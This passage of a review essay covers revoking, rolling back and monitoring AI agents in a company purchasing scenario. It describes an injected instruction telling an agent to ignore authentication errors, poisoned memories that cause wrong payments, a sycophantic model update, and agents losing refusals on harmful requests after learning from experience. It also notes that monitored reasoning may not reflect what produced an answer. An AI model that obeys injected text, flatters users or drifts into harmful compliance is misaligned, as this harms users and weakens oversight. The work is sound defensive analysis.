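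Chains of offline tokens are harder to revoke. If the purchasing agent narrows a token and passes it on without contacting the issuer, the issuer may not know that the new token exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, calls this problem "largely unsolved". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes two remedies. Each token could refer to its parent, so that a service can check the whole chain, or the issuer could publish a short cryptographic value that services check every token against. Both require recent information from elsewhere, which loses some of the benefit of offline checks.

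The OpenID Foundation paper also recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a lot in five minutes. A limit of ten payments bounds the harm even if the revocation never arrives. But like a spending limit, it needs a count kept outside the agent and shared by all the services that accept the credential.

### Credentials that need a regular heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that sub-agents should lose their authority unless their parent keeps renewing it. Every ten seconds, the purchasing agent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to its helpers. When the invoice checker wants to use the invoice service, the following happens:

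1. The service sends the checker a random challenge.
2. The checker signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat and returns both.
3. The service checks both signatures, checks that the checker's credential belongs to this parent, and refuses any heartbeat more than three periods old.

The service needs only a clock and the parent's public key. If the company stops the purchasing agent, the heartbeats stop too, and its helpers lose access within

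W + Δ + ε,

where W is the greatest age allowed for a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds), and ε is the error in the service's clock. With these settings, the exposure was 39.2 seconds in Deochake's basic test, but it rose to 80 seconds when the service's clock ran 45 seconds slow. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, calls the design a 90-fold improvement, but that compares a 40-second limit with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

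Deochake also tested the design on five agents that used GPT-4o-mini. After the parent stopped, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made another 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left when the test ended. Agents with heartbeats, set to allow at most 20 seconds of exposure, made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed.

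Heartbeats shorten only the time between stopping the parent and stopping its helpers. Someone still has to notice the problem, and noticing it took most of the time in the Drift case. A thief who has the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake proposes keeping that key in secure hardware, but if a thief got it, the company would have to send a message to every service.

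The design also stops honest agents when heartbeats don't arrive. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Most of these refusals probably came from agents that lost their first heartbeat, because an agent that has received one must miss four in a row before it loses access. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but a real network outage would block all the heartbeats at once, and every helper would stop within about 40 seconds.

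Zhu and Wang's population ledger could use heartbeats to extend an ancestor cut to services that can't reach the ledger. For helpers whose work can safely pause, this seems better than very short-lived tokens, because the issuer doesn't have to sign a new token for each helper every few minutes.

### Withdrawing one delegation from a shared agent

In Deochake's design each agent has one parent, but several agents may share a helper. Suppose the purchasing agent and an audit agent both delegate work to the invoice checker, which uses a text-reading agent. If the company then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation and the system revokes everything below that link, the checker and the text reader stop, even though the audit agent still authorises them.

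VERA removes only the authority that depended on the withdrawn link. It treats the delegations as a graph G, in which an agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain leads to it from an original grant. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a chain, withdrawing link e should stop

reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e).

In this example, that set is empty, because the audit agent still authorises both helpers.

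The calculation has to consider all withdrawals together. If the company withdraws the purchasing agent's and the audit agent's delegations at once, considering each link alone suggests that no agent loses authority, but with both links gone, the checker and the text reader should stop. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of cases. A company is most likely to make this mistake in an emergency, when it withdraws many delegations at once.

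The operator on each side of a delegation signs a record of it, so that a service can check the result without asking a central server. The receiving agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted, which prevents anyone from hiding a valid delegation to make an agent look cut off. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took just under half a second, and a service does this once for each revocation, not for each call.

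Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where another agent still authorised a shared helper, VERA kept the helper active, while revoking everything below the link stopped it. These results follow directly from the two rules, so the test mainly shows that the software works. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent. This suggests that shared helpers are common, although the graphs show the order of steps, not grants of authority.

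A rule that revokes only agents in the company's own register can instead revoke too few. If the text reader belongs to a supplier, it may keep working after losing its last authorisation. In the LangGraph tests, such a rule missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects of a withdrawal crossed an organisational boundary.

VERA assumes that one remaining authorisation is enough. A company that requires both a manager and an auditor to authorise the checker needs a different calculation. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation, so a service that hasn't received it will still accept the old delegation. And the checker may continue a job for the purchasing agent while relying on authority it received from the audit agent.

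### Work that outlives the token

The strongest argument against relying on expiry is that an agent can start something that no longer needs its token. At 12:04, the purchasing agent schedules a payment for Friday, and its token expires at 12:05. If the bank checks authority only when it accepts an order, it will still send the money on Friday. A nightly job may run under the scheduler's own account, and a password that the agent obtained for a helper may have no expiry date. Zhou and Zhang add that a message can wait in a queue while somebody withdraws the approval for it or the recipient's details change.

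Sometimes the company wants work to continue after the agent's token expires. A properly approved payment should still go out on Friday unless the company has since found that the agent was compromised. Expiry only limits when an agent may give instructions, so it can't determine whether an earlier instruction should still be carried out.

Stopping the agent's program doesn't solve this either. *Stop Means Stop* tested the stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a framework reported a run as cancelled or timed out. One reason is that a framework can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. If the tool is already sending an email, the email may go out after the user sees that the run was cancelled. The tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does. Some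 frameworks handled some of the cases correctly, which suggests developers can fix at least part of the problem.

### Proving that a grant can cause nothing more

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) write that before a company can say a grant is finished, it would need to know that nothing that depends on the grant can cause another protected effect. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original grant. Other grants can remain active.

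Suppose the company withdraws the purchasing agent's grant. Zhu and Wang's procedure works as follows:

1. **Cut.** A ledger retires the grant, so nobody can use it to issue or widen authority. In the same transaction, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit that depend on the grant.
2. **Fences.** Each service on the list sets up a fence, after which it refuses any new action under the old grant. The bank may accept a payment after the cut but before its fence is in place. It must then produce a receipt showing exactly what it accepted and when.
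3. **Accounting for remaining work.** Each service reports the jobs, credentials, reservations and payments that depended on the grant. It must close each one, show that it accepted the action before the fence, or move the work to another valid grant.
4. **Accounting for messages.** Every message between services has its own identifier. The ledger's list must match both the messages sent and the messages whose fate is known, which means that the receiver accepted them, a fence rejected them, or they expired.

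The last step is necessary because two services can both report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Each message needs its own identifier because a duplicate could make up for a lost message in a simple total.

The third step also lets the shared invoice checker continue the purchasing agent's job under the audit agent's grant, but only if that grant already covers the same job and the ledger records the change. The checker can't simply relabel the job as the audit agent's.

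After this, a verifier gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has provided the necessary evidence, and no action under the old grant remains possible.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows something still open, such as a scheduled payment.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, and there is no proof that anything is still open.

Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. If the bank doesn't answer, the company can't assume the payment has stopped. If a service offers no way to list or block pending work, the verdict may stay indeterminate forever. This is inconvenient but reasonable, because a service that has finished and one that is about to act can look identical from outside.

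Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, an agent scheduled an action and someone then cancelled its task. In both cases with cancellation alone, the action still went through after the system had acknowledged the cancellation. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. The prototype rejected the action in both cases with a cut and a fence. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had read the ledger before the cut.

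The remaining cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and shared work, and all 17 ended as Zhu and Wang expected. A separately written checker matched every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The tests represented actions as records in a local program and used no real bank, queue or cloud service, so the results don't show whether real services can supply the evidence or how long it would take to collect. Zhu and Wang also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is always correct, provided that the list of services is complete, every protected action passes through a fence, and the services report honestly. The verdict doesn't mean that anyone has recovered money the agent had already spent.

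Most companies probably can't get this much evidence from all the services their agents use, but they can still apply the idea to the few effects that matter most. For example, the company could keep all scheduled payments in its own broker, which would check the grant again on Friday before sending the order to the bank. The purchasing agent's token could then expire after five minutes without leaving the company committed to every payment the agent had scheduled.

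### Retiring an agent

An agent can keep renewing short-lived tokens long after anyone needs the agent. If its tokens last five minutes, it renews them 105,120 times a year, and each renewal can succeed automatically. The grant, any refresh tokens, and the keys the agent uses to request new tokens all need their own end dates, and a person should have to decide whether to extend them.

Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's register entry: registered, active, suspended and retired. The company might suspend the purchasing agent when it makes unusual calls, when someone changes its model, or when its credentials may have leaked. Suspension lets the company act before it knows what went wrong. If the agent turns out to be fine, the company can reactivate it. Otherwise, or if the agent's job is over, the company can retire it.

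Somebody has to make these decisions, so Surapani and colleagues want the company to name an owner before it issues any credentials. But owners change jobs, and if Maria leaves the company, closing her account may not stop an agent that has its own credentials. The register could suspend the agent automatically until somebody else accepts responsibility for it. This would sometimes interrupt useful work, but it seems better than leaving the agent running with nobody responsible for it.

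It isn't clear how common ownerless agents are. The industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues repeat cover machine accounts in general and how organisations issue credentials to agents, not how many agents have no owner. A company that has lost track of its agents may also be unable to answer a survey accurately.

Surapani and colleagues keep retirement separate from deletion because investigators may later need the agent's records. The company also needs the records to find the agent's scheduled jobs, its helpers and the passwords it created. If the company deletes the agent's register entry first, it may lose the only list of what it still has to shut down. The records also help if someone restores the agent from a backup, since the restored copy may include approvals the agent has already used.

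## Does rolling an agent back make it safe?

A restored agent may hold approvals that it has already used, but rollback is still useful because it is quick. A company can remove a faulty version before it understands the fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version. The rollback could not change what ChatGPT had already told people.

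Rollback also makes it easier for an agent to experiment, because it can try a risky repair or compare two suppliers and then return to a saved point instead of restarting the whole job. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context (the text its model works from) together with its working environment, and keeps a record of earlier attempts so the agent can learn from them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

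### What a version rollback has to restore

When the company reinstalls last month's version of the purchasing agent, it should restore the model, instructions and tools together, because it tested them together. Otherwise, the old instructions may mention a tool that has since been renamed, or the old model may misread a new tool's description.

The company can restore only the parts it controls. The provider may have withdrawn last month's model, and a tool on somebody else's server will run its current code even if the agent expects an older version. The old version of the agent may also have a security flaw that the update fixed, which is why update systems normally refuse older signed files.

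Permissions need different treatment. If the company barred a supplier last week, restoring last month's permissions would let the agent pay that supplier again. The restored agent should instead get

permissions after rollback = permissions of the old version ∩ permissions the company allows now.

This prevents the rollback from reviving withdrawn permissions or giving the old version powers that nobody tested it with. Zhu and Wang's ledger does something similar for budgets by treating the restored agent as a new generation.

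Memory is the hardest part to roll back. If the agent approved odd invoices because of a false note about a supplier, last month's model will read the same note and may make the same mistake. The company could restore last month's memory as well, but the agent would then lose a month of correct notes. The false note may also be older than the saved copy, in which case it would still be there after the restore.

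### Removing a harmful memory

Agents are not very good at cleaning their own memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one case, a supplier's document contains a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the end date, and in July it pays an account that is no longer in use.

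The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it also caused the intended harm in a later task. The researchers separately gave each agent that had stored harmful content the same general request to clean up its memory. The agents removed the harmful content and kept all the useful memories in 56.1% of these cases. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points. The figures are approximate because a language model judged most of the results, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

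Deletion works much better when the harmful memory is already known. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the known harmful memory restored clean answers in more than 90% of affected cases at three levels of the benchmark, so the main difficulty is probably finding that memory.

Even then, the agent may have copied the error elsewhere. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that stored the same wrong button label in three places: its raw evidence, an observation drawn from that evidence, and a short answer. Deleting all three memories didn't correct the agent's final answer. The system also had to repeat the affected steps and look up the page again.

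Harmful text can also be part of a useful memory. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 harmful entries of five kinds, which scored each recovery method by

score = harmonic mean(share of harm removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the harm returning.

Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. A filter for suspicious content scored only 0.036 overall, because the harmful entries were plausible statements with no obvious signs of an attack. When a harmful instruction was inside an otherwise true entry, no automatic method could remove it without destroying the entry, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

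The company therefore needs a record of where each memory came from and what the agent later derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends rolling back the original memory and its descendants, such as summaries, and then running tests. It also notes that a company can measure how complete a rollback is only for the descendants it has found. For the purchasing agent, a sensible approach would be to quarantine everything it has written since the first suspicious event and let a person readmit notes that they can check against the supplier register.

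### Choosing a checkpoint early enough

Rolling back to a checkpoint has a similar problem, because the checkpoint may already contain the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had reached shared state, which restoring the agent's own state doesn't cover.

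The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. The latest checkpoint will therefore often contain the fault. An agent that saves only its last few steps may have no clean checkpoint left by the time somebody notices.

Wang and colleagues based these judgements on reading records and didn't rerun the agents. A language model did the labelling, and most of its labels couldn't be checked against human ones. The tasks were mostly questions and programming problems in isolated environments, so the study has no examples of payments or other outside effects that a restore would not undo.

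### Repeated payments and reused approvals

Zheng and colleagues, who proposed ACRFence in March 2026, tested what happens to an agent's outside effects after a rollback. They used the coding agent Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. In ten runs, a failure returned the agent to an earlier checkpoint after it had made a transfer, and each time it paid again under a new reference number. In ten control runs without a restore, it never paid twice.

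Ten runs are too few to establish an exact rate, because even if duplicates occurred only 74% of the time, ten out of ten would still happen about once in 20 experiments. But they do show that a company can't rely on the model to produce the same request twice. Even setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its word choice, doesn't guarantee identical output, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

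The result also depends on the model choosing the reference number. Ordinary code could instead derive the number from the approved invoice, so a repeated payment would carry the same number however the model worded the request. The bank could then return the original receipt, or refuse the request if the amount had changed.

Zheng and colleagues also tested single-use approvals. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's records, and the agent deletes them. Someone then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, so it holds the approval again and has no memory of using it. In both trials with a server that checked only the approval's signature, the server accepted the reused approval. A server that kept a record of used approvals refused every reuse.

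Two trials are more informative here than so small a number would usually be, because the approval is identical before and after its first use, and a server that checks only the signature cannot detect reuse. Identifying the customer in the approval would stop anyone from using it to delete another customer's records, but not from repeating the original action.

Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

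### Five ways a faithful restore can go wrong

*Safe to Resume?*, from August 2026, describes a broader condition called execution continuity. Everything an agent carries across a restore, such as a test result or an approval, must still be consistent with the rest of the agent's state and with outside events, as it would be in a valid run without a rollback.

For example, an agent removes malware from a program, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the infected files but keeps the scan result. The agent may now release the infected program as verified, even though nobody forged the scan or damaged the checkpoint.

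*Safe to Resume?* reports tests of five systems that save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own record of the agent's progress. Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual computer, including the programs running on it. The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, making 1,735 runs, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run. They looked for five kinds of failure:

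| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's record says a file passed its checks, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The files predate a fix, but the conversation says the fix passed its tests | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
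| The repeated work turns out differently | A test that checks a random sample finds a defect the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost its record of an outside effect | The agent creates a second access key and forgets that the first one still works | 2.3% |

A run can have several of these failures, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task. That includes many ordinary errors, so the shares aren't rates of successful attack. However, the researchers built attacks for a sample of 30 failures, assuming the agent was using a malicious skill, and all 30 worked.

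The last figure would probably be much higher for a purchasing agent, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services. An agent that pays invoices all day has many more chances to lose track of a payment.

Saving more state solves part of the problem. E2B saves files and running programs together, so it had neither of the first two failures. Cline, which lets users restore the files and the task history separately, restored parts from different moments in 72% of runs. But repeated work still turned out differently in about half of E2B's runs, and a snapshot of the agent's computer can't include the bank's records.

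Another test from the same study shows how an outside change can misdirect an approved action. The user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. After a restore, the agent's record still named that mailbox, but the mail service had since switched to the user's real one. The agent added the rule again, which forwarded real emails. The request should have named the mailbox instead of applying to whichever one was open.

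Vague wording in saved state causes similar mistakes. The researchers found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If an agent saves "pay the invoices that are due now" and resumes a week later, it may pay different invoices. Saving the date and the invoice numbers would avoid this.

### Six rules for resuming work

The systems in these tests don't agree on what resuming means. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract of six rules:

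1. The agent continues from the last saved point, or from a state that the system can reconstruct exactly from saved records.
2. Each effect happens at most once on a given branch of the work.
3. If someone deliberately returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
4. The system refuses to save invalid state.
5. One approval permits one continuation, and repeating the same message causes no further effect.
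6. Identical saved records always lead to the same recovery decision.

Khan also requires that the work can eventually finish, because a system that refused every attempt to resume would otherwise satisfy all six rules.

The tests covered five frameworks and used fixed programs in place of language models. Any repeated effect therefore came from the framework and not from a model changing its mind. The results after a crash or restore varied widely:

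| Framework | What happened |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Repeated completed work after a crash, against its documentation |
| CrewAI | Repeated completed work, although its documentation promised otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated work before a pause in one common design, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Caused no repeated effects when it loaded the same saved state twice |

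CrewAI's failure would be easy to miss. After the restore, its internal counter had the correct final value, but a separate record showed that the completed step had run twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's own records looked normal.

LangGraph also broke the third rule. When someone returned to an approval and changed the answer, LangGraph reused the first answer. Khan repeated this test with two Claude models, and the same thing happened in all 80 runs. If a manager went back and changed "approve" to "reject", the agent could therefore continue as if the manager had approved.

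Khan proves that no system can always handle repeated messages correctly unless requests for a new branch carry some kind of marker. Suppose the system receives "approve" a second time for the same decision. The message may be an accidental duplicate, which should have no effect, or a deliberate request to run the step again on a new branch, which should. If the message is identical in both cases, the system must treat them the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random would still leave it wrong at least half the time in one case. An explicit "start a new branch" field solves the problem.

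### One approval that several programs can use

A single approval can also cause an action to run several times without any restore. LangGraph handled repeated messages correctly when they arrived one after another, but not when several programs answered the same paused approval at about the same time. Each program found the approval unused and ran the action.

Khan ran 400 tests with between 2 and 16 programs and two kinds of database. The approved action should have happened 400 times but happened 2,628 times. When 16 programs responded at once, all 16 carried out the action in every repetition on both databases. The approval could be reused for about as long as the approved step took to run, so a step that waits a minute for a language model leaves the approval open to reuse for about a minute.

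This could happen without an attacker if a message queue delivers the same approval to two servers, or if an operator starts a replacement during recovery while the original agent is still running.

The fix is to record the approval's use in the shared database before the step begins. The database allows only one record for each approval, so one program succeeds and the others stop. Khan first placed this check where LangGraph saves the answer, but the database then refused duplicates only after the action had happened. After Khan moved the check to where LangGraph reads the paused job, the action ran once in each of ten repetitions on each database, and once in each of ten tests with programs on two separate machines.

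The check is optional in Khan's software because LangGraph uses the same operation to inspect a paused job and to resume it. Someone who only wanted to inspect the job could use up its approval unless they marked the request as an inspection. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, and hasn't tested what happens when a network split stops some machines from reaching each other.

### How to repair checkpoint rollback

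Saving a checkpoint just before or just after a payment does not make rollback safe. If the agent pays first and fails before saving, it may pay again once restored. If it saves first and fails before paying, the restored agent may believe that it made a payment it never sent. *Safe to Resume?* reports a test of both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, with a failure placed between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 tasks, and saving first in 93.

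The most reliable fix is for the receiving service to keep a record, such as the bank's list of past reference numbers or the approval service's list of used approvals. The service must keep this record for at least as long as anyone might restore an old checkpoint. The bank's list helps only if a repeated payment has the same reference number as the original.

A company can also keep its own log, outside the agent, of what the agent does. With ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools would record each irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as a recorded one, the program would return the recorded answer without acting again. If the recipient or amount had changed, the program would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. It would also warn the agent before the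 agent tried to reuse an approval that had already been used.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built this defence, although Wang and colleagues list it as a prototype. The model that compares requests could make mistakes or be misled by text in the request. For payments, it would be safer to use ordinary code to compare the invoice number, recipient and amount, and to use a model only for tools whose requests have no fixed format.

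If the agent crashes after sending a payment request but before the log records the bank's response, the log won't show whether the bank paid. The program must then check with the bank before trying again, as AID-Guard does.

Transactions can remove part of this uncertainty. The agent writes a payment order to an outbox, a list of effects waiting to happen, and the database saves the order and the agent's progress in one transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. A separate program then sends the stored order, using the same reference number if it has to retry, so the language model never rewrites it. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds effects in an outbox and checks them as a group before releasing any. An outbox suits payments and emails that can wait a few seconds, but not a task in which the agent needs each answer before it can choose the next step.

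If an effect has already happened, the company can try compensation, a second action meant to offset the first. Wang and colleagues describe Planarian, which records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. The purchasing agent could cancel an order or request a refund. But the supplier may refuse, and a refund request also has an effect outside the system, so the agent could cause a new problem by accidentally sending it twice.

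### Checking a rollback against the full record

These repairs deal with individual actions, but a rollback can also create an unsafe combination of actions. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If it continues with the second supplier and later merges the two branches, the school may pay for two laptops.

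Their checker decides whether such a change is safe before it takes effect. It uses a record that the agent can't alter and that contains four kinds of information:

- the steps of the task and the results it must still deliver
- which tool calls refer to the same real action
- what the system has already authorised and how far each call has progressed
- which rules apply to calls that are under way during the change

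The checker lists every way of finishing the task that obeys the rules. It then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to complete. The agent may continue only in the ways that remain. If none remain, the checker rejects the rollback and produces a proof that no safe way exists. The researchers verified the central parts of the method in the proof-checking language Lean.

The second kind of information, the links between calls, is easy to overlook. A log might contain two calls to "approve purchase" and one approval. Without a link, the checker can't determine whether the second call repeats the first or is for a new laptop. The researchers prove that two records can contain the same calls and approvals but require opposite decisions because their links differ.

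A rollback can also become unsafe while the checker is working if another branch makes progress. The system therefore rechecks the current record and switches to the new rules in a single step, so that each overlapping call follows either the old rules or the new ones.

This is the strongest guarantee available for checkpoint rollback, but it requires the company to describe the possible steps and results in advance. That is realistic for buying a laptop or paying an invoice, but much harder for an agent that invents its own steps. The guarantee doesn't cover tool calls that bypass the checker. The checker also can't confirm that a supplier received the money, because it only controls authorisations.

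### Effects that nobody can undo

Like revocation, rollback can't recall information that someone has already received. If the purchasing agent emails a price list to the wrong supplier, the company can ask the supplier to delete it but can't check every copy. A leaked password is easier to deal with, because the company can replace it.

Other effects are reversible only for a while. A bank may stop a payment before it completes, but afterwards the company depends on the recipient or the courts to return the money. The company can restore deleted files from a separate backup, if one exists. If someone acted on the agent's bad advice, correcting the advice doesn't reverse what they did. The company needs a check before the agent does things like these, because afterwards it can only limit the damage.

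### Testing a rollback before relying on it

A company could test its purchasing agent with simulated banks, mail servers and approval services that keep their own records. It would stop the agent each time the system saves something, restore it and let it finish. Khan did this for a small task with five saves. Completed work ran again after the restore at all four saves before the end of the task. Someone who tested only one crash might have dismissed the repeated work as bad luck.

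The test should also change conditions while the agent is stopped, for example by withdrawing a permission, switching the active mailbox or marking an approval as used. Several programs should try to resume the same job at once. For version rollback, the testers should plant a false memory, let the agent summarise it, and check after the repair whether the falsehood returns in later sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes this kind of check fairer by including agents that never saw the deleted information for comparison, since an agent might arrive at it independently.

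The testers should judge the rollback by the outside services' records. It passes if each payment happened no more than once, no approval worked twice, no withdrawn permission returned and the agent finished its legitimate work. If the test can't establish whether a payment went out, the agent should stop and ask instead of trying again. Passing would show that the rollback is safe only for the services and failures tested, so the company would need to repeat the test whenever it adds a tool that can cause a new kind of effect.

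## Can monitoring show that a changed agent is still the approved one?

A company can suspend an agent or roll it back only after somebody notices that something is wrong. If the purchasing agent learns from every invoice, nobody can review each note it writes, and the hash of its tools will still match the approved one however it uses them. Supporters of monitoring would therefore record how the approved agent behaves, keep comparing the current agent's behaviour with that record, and step in when the two differ too much.

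### Changed behaviour, permissions or surroundings

Suppose the purchasing agent starts approving invoices that have no matching order. People might call this "drift", but they use the word for three different problems:

- **Changed behaviour:** given the same invoice and the same tools as last month, the agent now makes a different decision. This is behavioural drift.
- **Changed permissions:** someone has given the agent a wider token or a new tool, so it can approve invoices that it previously had to pass to a person.
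- **Changed surroundings:** the agent works as before, but suppliers have adopted a new invoice format that it misreads.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* how the interfaces and tools that agents rely on keep changing after release.

Changed permissions are the easiest to detect because a company can compare records, as in capability-bound certificates and AgentRiskBOM. To tell a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings, the company can keep a copy of the approved agent and give both versions the same invoices. If they decide differently, the agent has changed. If both do worse on this month's invoices than on last month's, the surroundings have probably changed. This test works only while the company can still run the old version.

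### From a baseline to an alarm

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe a monitoring system for banks that has all the usual parts. For the agents that could do the most damage, it works like this:

1. **Baseline.** Before approval, the bank runs the agent at least 500 times on tasks that cover its job, including unusual and hostile inputs. People check at least a tenth of the runs.
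2. **Repeated measurement.** Once the agent is in use, the system collects its 100 most recent runs.
3. **Distance.** Software turns the agent's written reasoning in each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It averages the baseline embeddings into a vector g and the recent ones into a vector p, and computes D = 1 − cos(g, p). The distance is zero if the two averages point the same way.
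4. **Threshold.** The bank chooses a distance that an unchanged agent would exceed only 5% of the time.
5. **Response.** If D is above the threshold, a person reviews recent runs. If it is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or the review is still open after two days, the system suspends the agent.

The threshold should be set using samples of the same sizes as those in the real comparison, which is between 500 runs and 100. Narayanan and Nagaraj do this by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline runs. Repeatedly splitting the 500 baseline runs in half and measuring the distance between the halves sets the threshold too low, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. The variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in the real comparison and 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves, so an unchanged agent is typically about 50% further from its baseline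 than the halves are from each other. In a simulation, the half-split method raised false alarms for about 90% of the unchanged high-risk agents.

They monitor reasoning because an agent can keep giving the same answers for different reasons. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and a small difference in meaning can have large consequences. For example, "Pay account 4417" and "pay account 4471" would have almost the same embedding but send the money to different accounts. For the purchasing agent, I expect simple statistics to be at least as useful as monitoring its reasoning, such as the share of invoices it approves without an order and the number of new accounts it pays.

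Monitoring live work also makes it hard to separate changes in the agent from changes in its surroundings. A month with many foreign invoices could move the average even if the agent has not changed. Repeating a fixed set of test tasks avoids this, but the agent may come to recognise them.

### How experience changed agents in experiments

Agents can lose safe behaviour while learning from harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its earlier attempts. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

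They also tested AFlow, which improves an agent's workflow, meaning the order in which the agent calls its model and combines the answers. After 20 rounds of optimisation on programming problems, the workflow produced three answers and chose one. The choosing step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

| What changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a warning added |
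|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent received a warning to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and the workflow's selection step received one to consider safety. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

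The underlying model did not change, so checking its files would have found nothing. A test of the agent's programming would probably have missed the problem too. A baseline therefore has to include requests the agent should refuse, even if they have little to do with its job. The memory test compares an agent that has strategies with one that has none, so some of the effect may come from the longer prompt rather than from what the agent learned. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

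How often a company should test an agent depends partly on how quickly the agent changes. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps for 200 steps as they trained on problems they had generated themselves. The models' safety declined gradually. A simulated customer-service agent instead behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then changed abruptly by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings.

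A monthly test would catch the gradual decline but could miss the sudden one for weeks, so a company should probably also test its agent whenever the agent stores a new rule about money or permissions. The researchers gave the service agent only ten test queries at a time, so each answer was worth ten percentage points and smaller changes could have gone unnoticed.

The same study found that agents are poor at judging whether tools they find for themselves are safe. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time, or 69% when told to check for safety first. The tests did not compare agents before and after a change, so they measure the risk of letting an agent collect tools, not behavioural drift.

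### Stopping a harmful change before it affects behaviour

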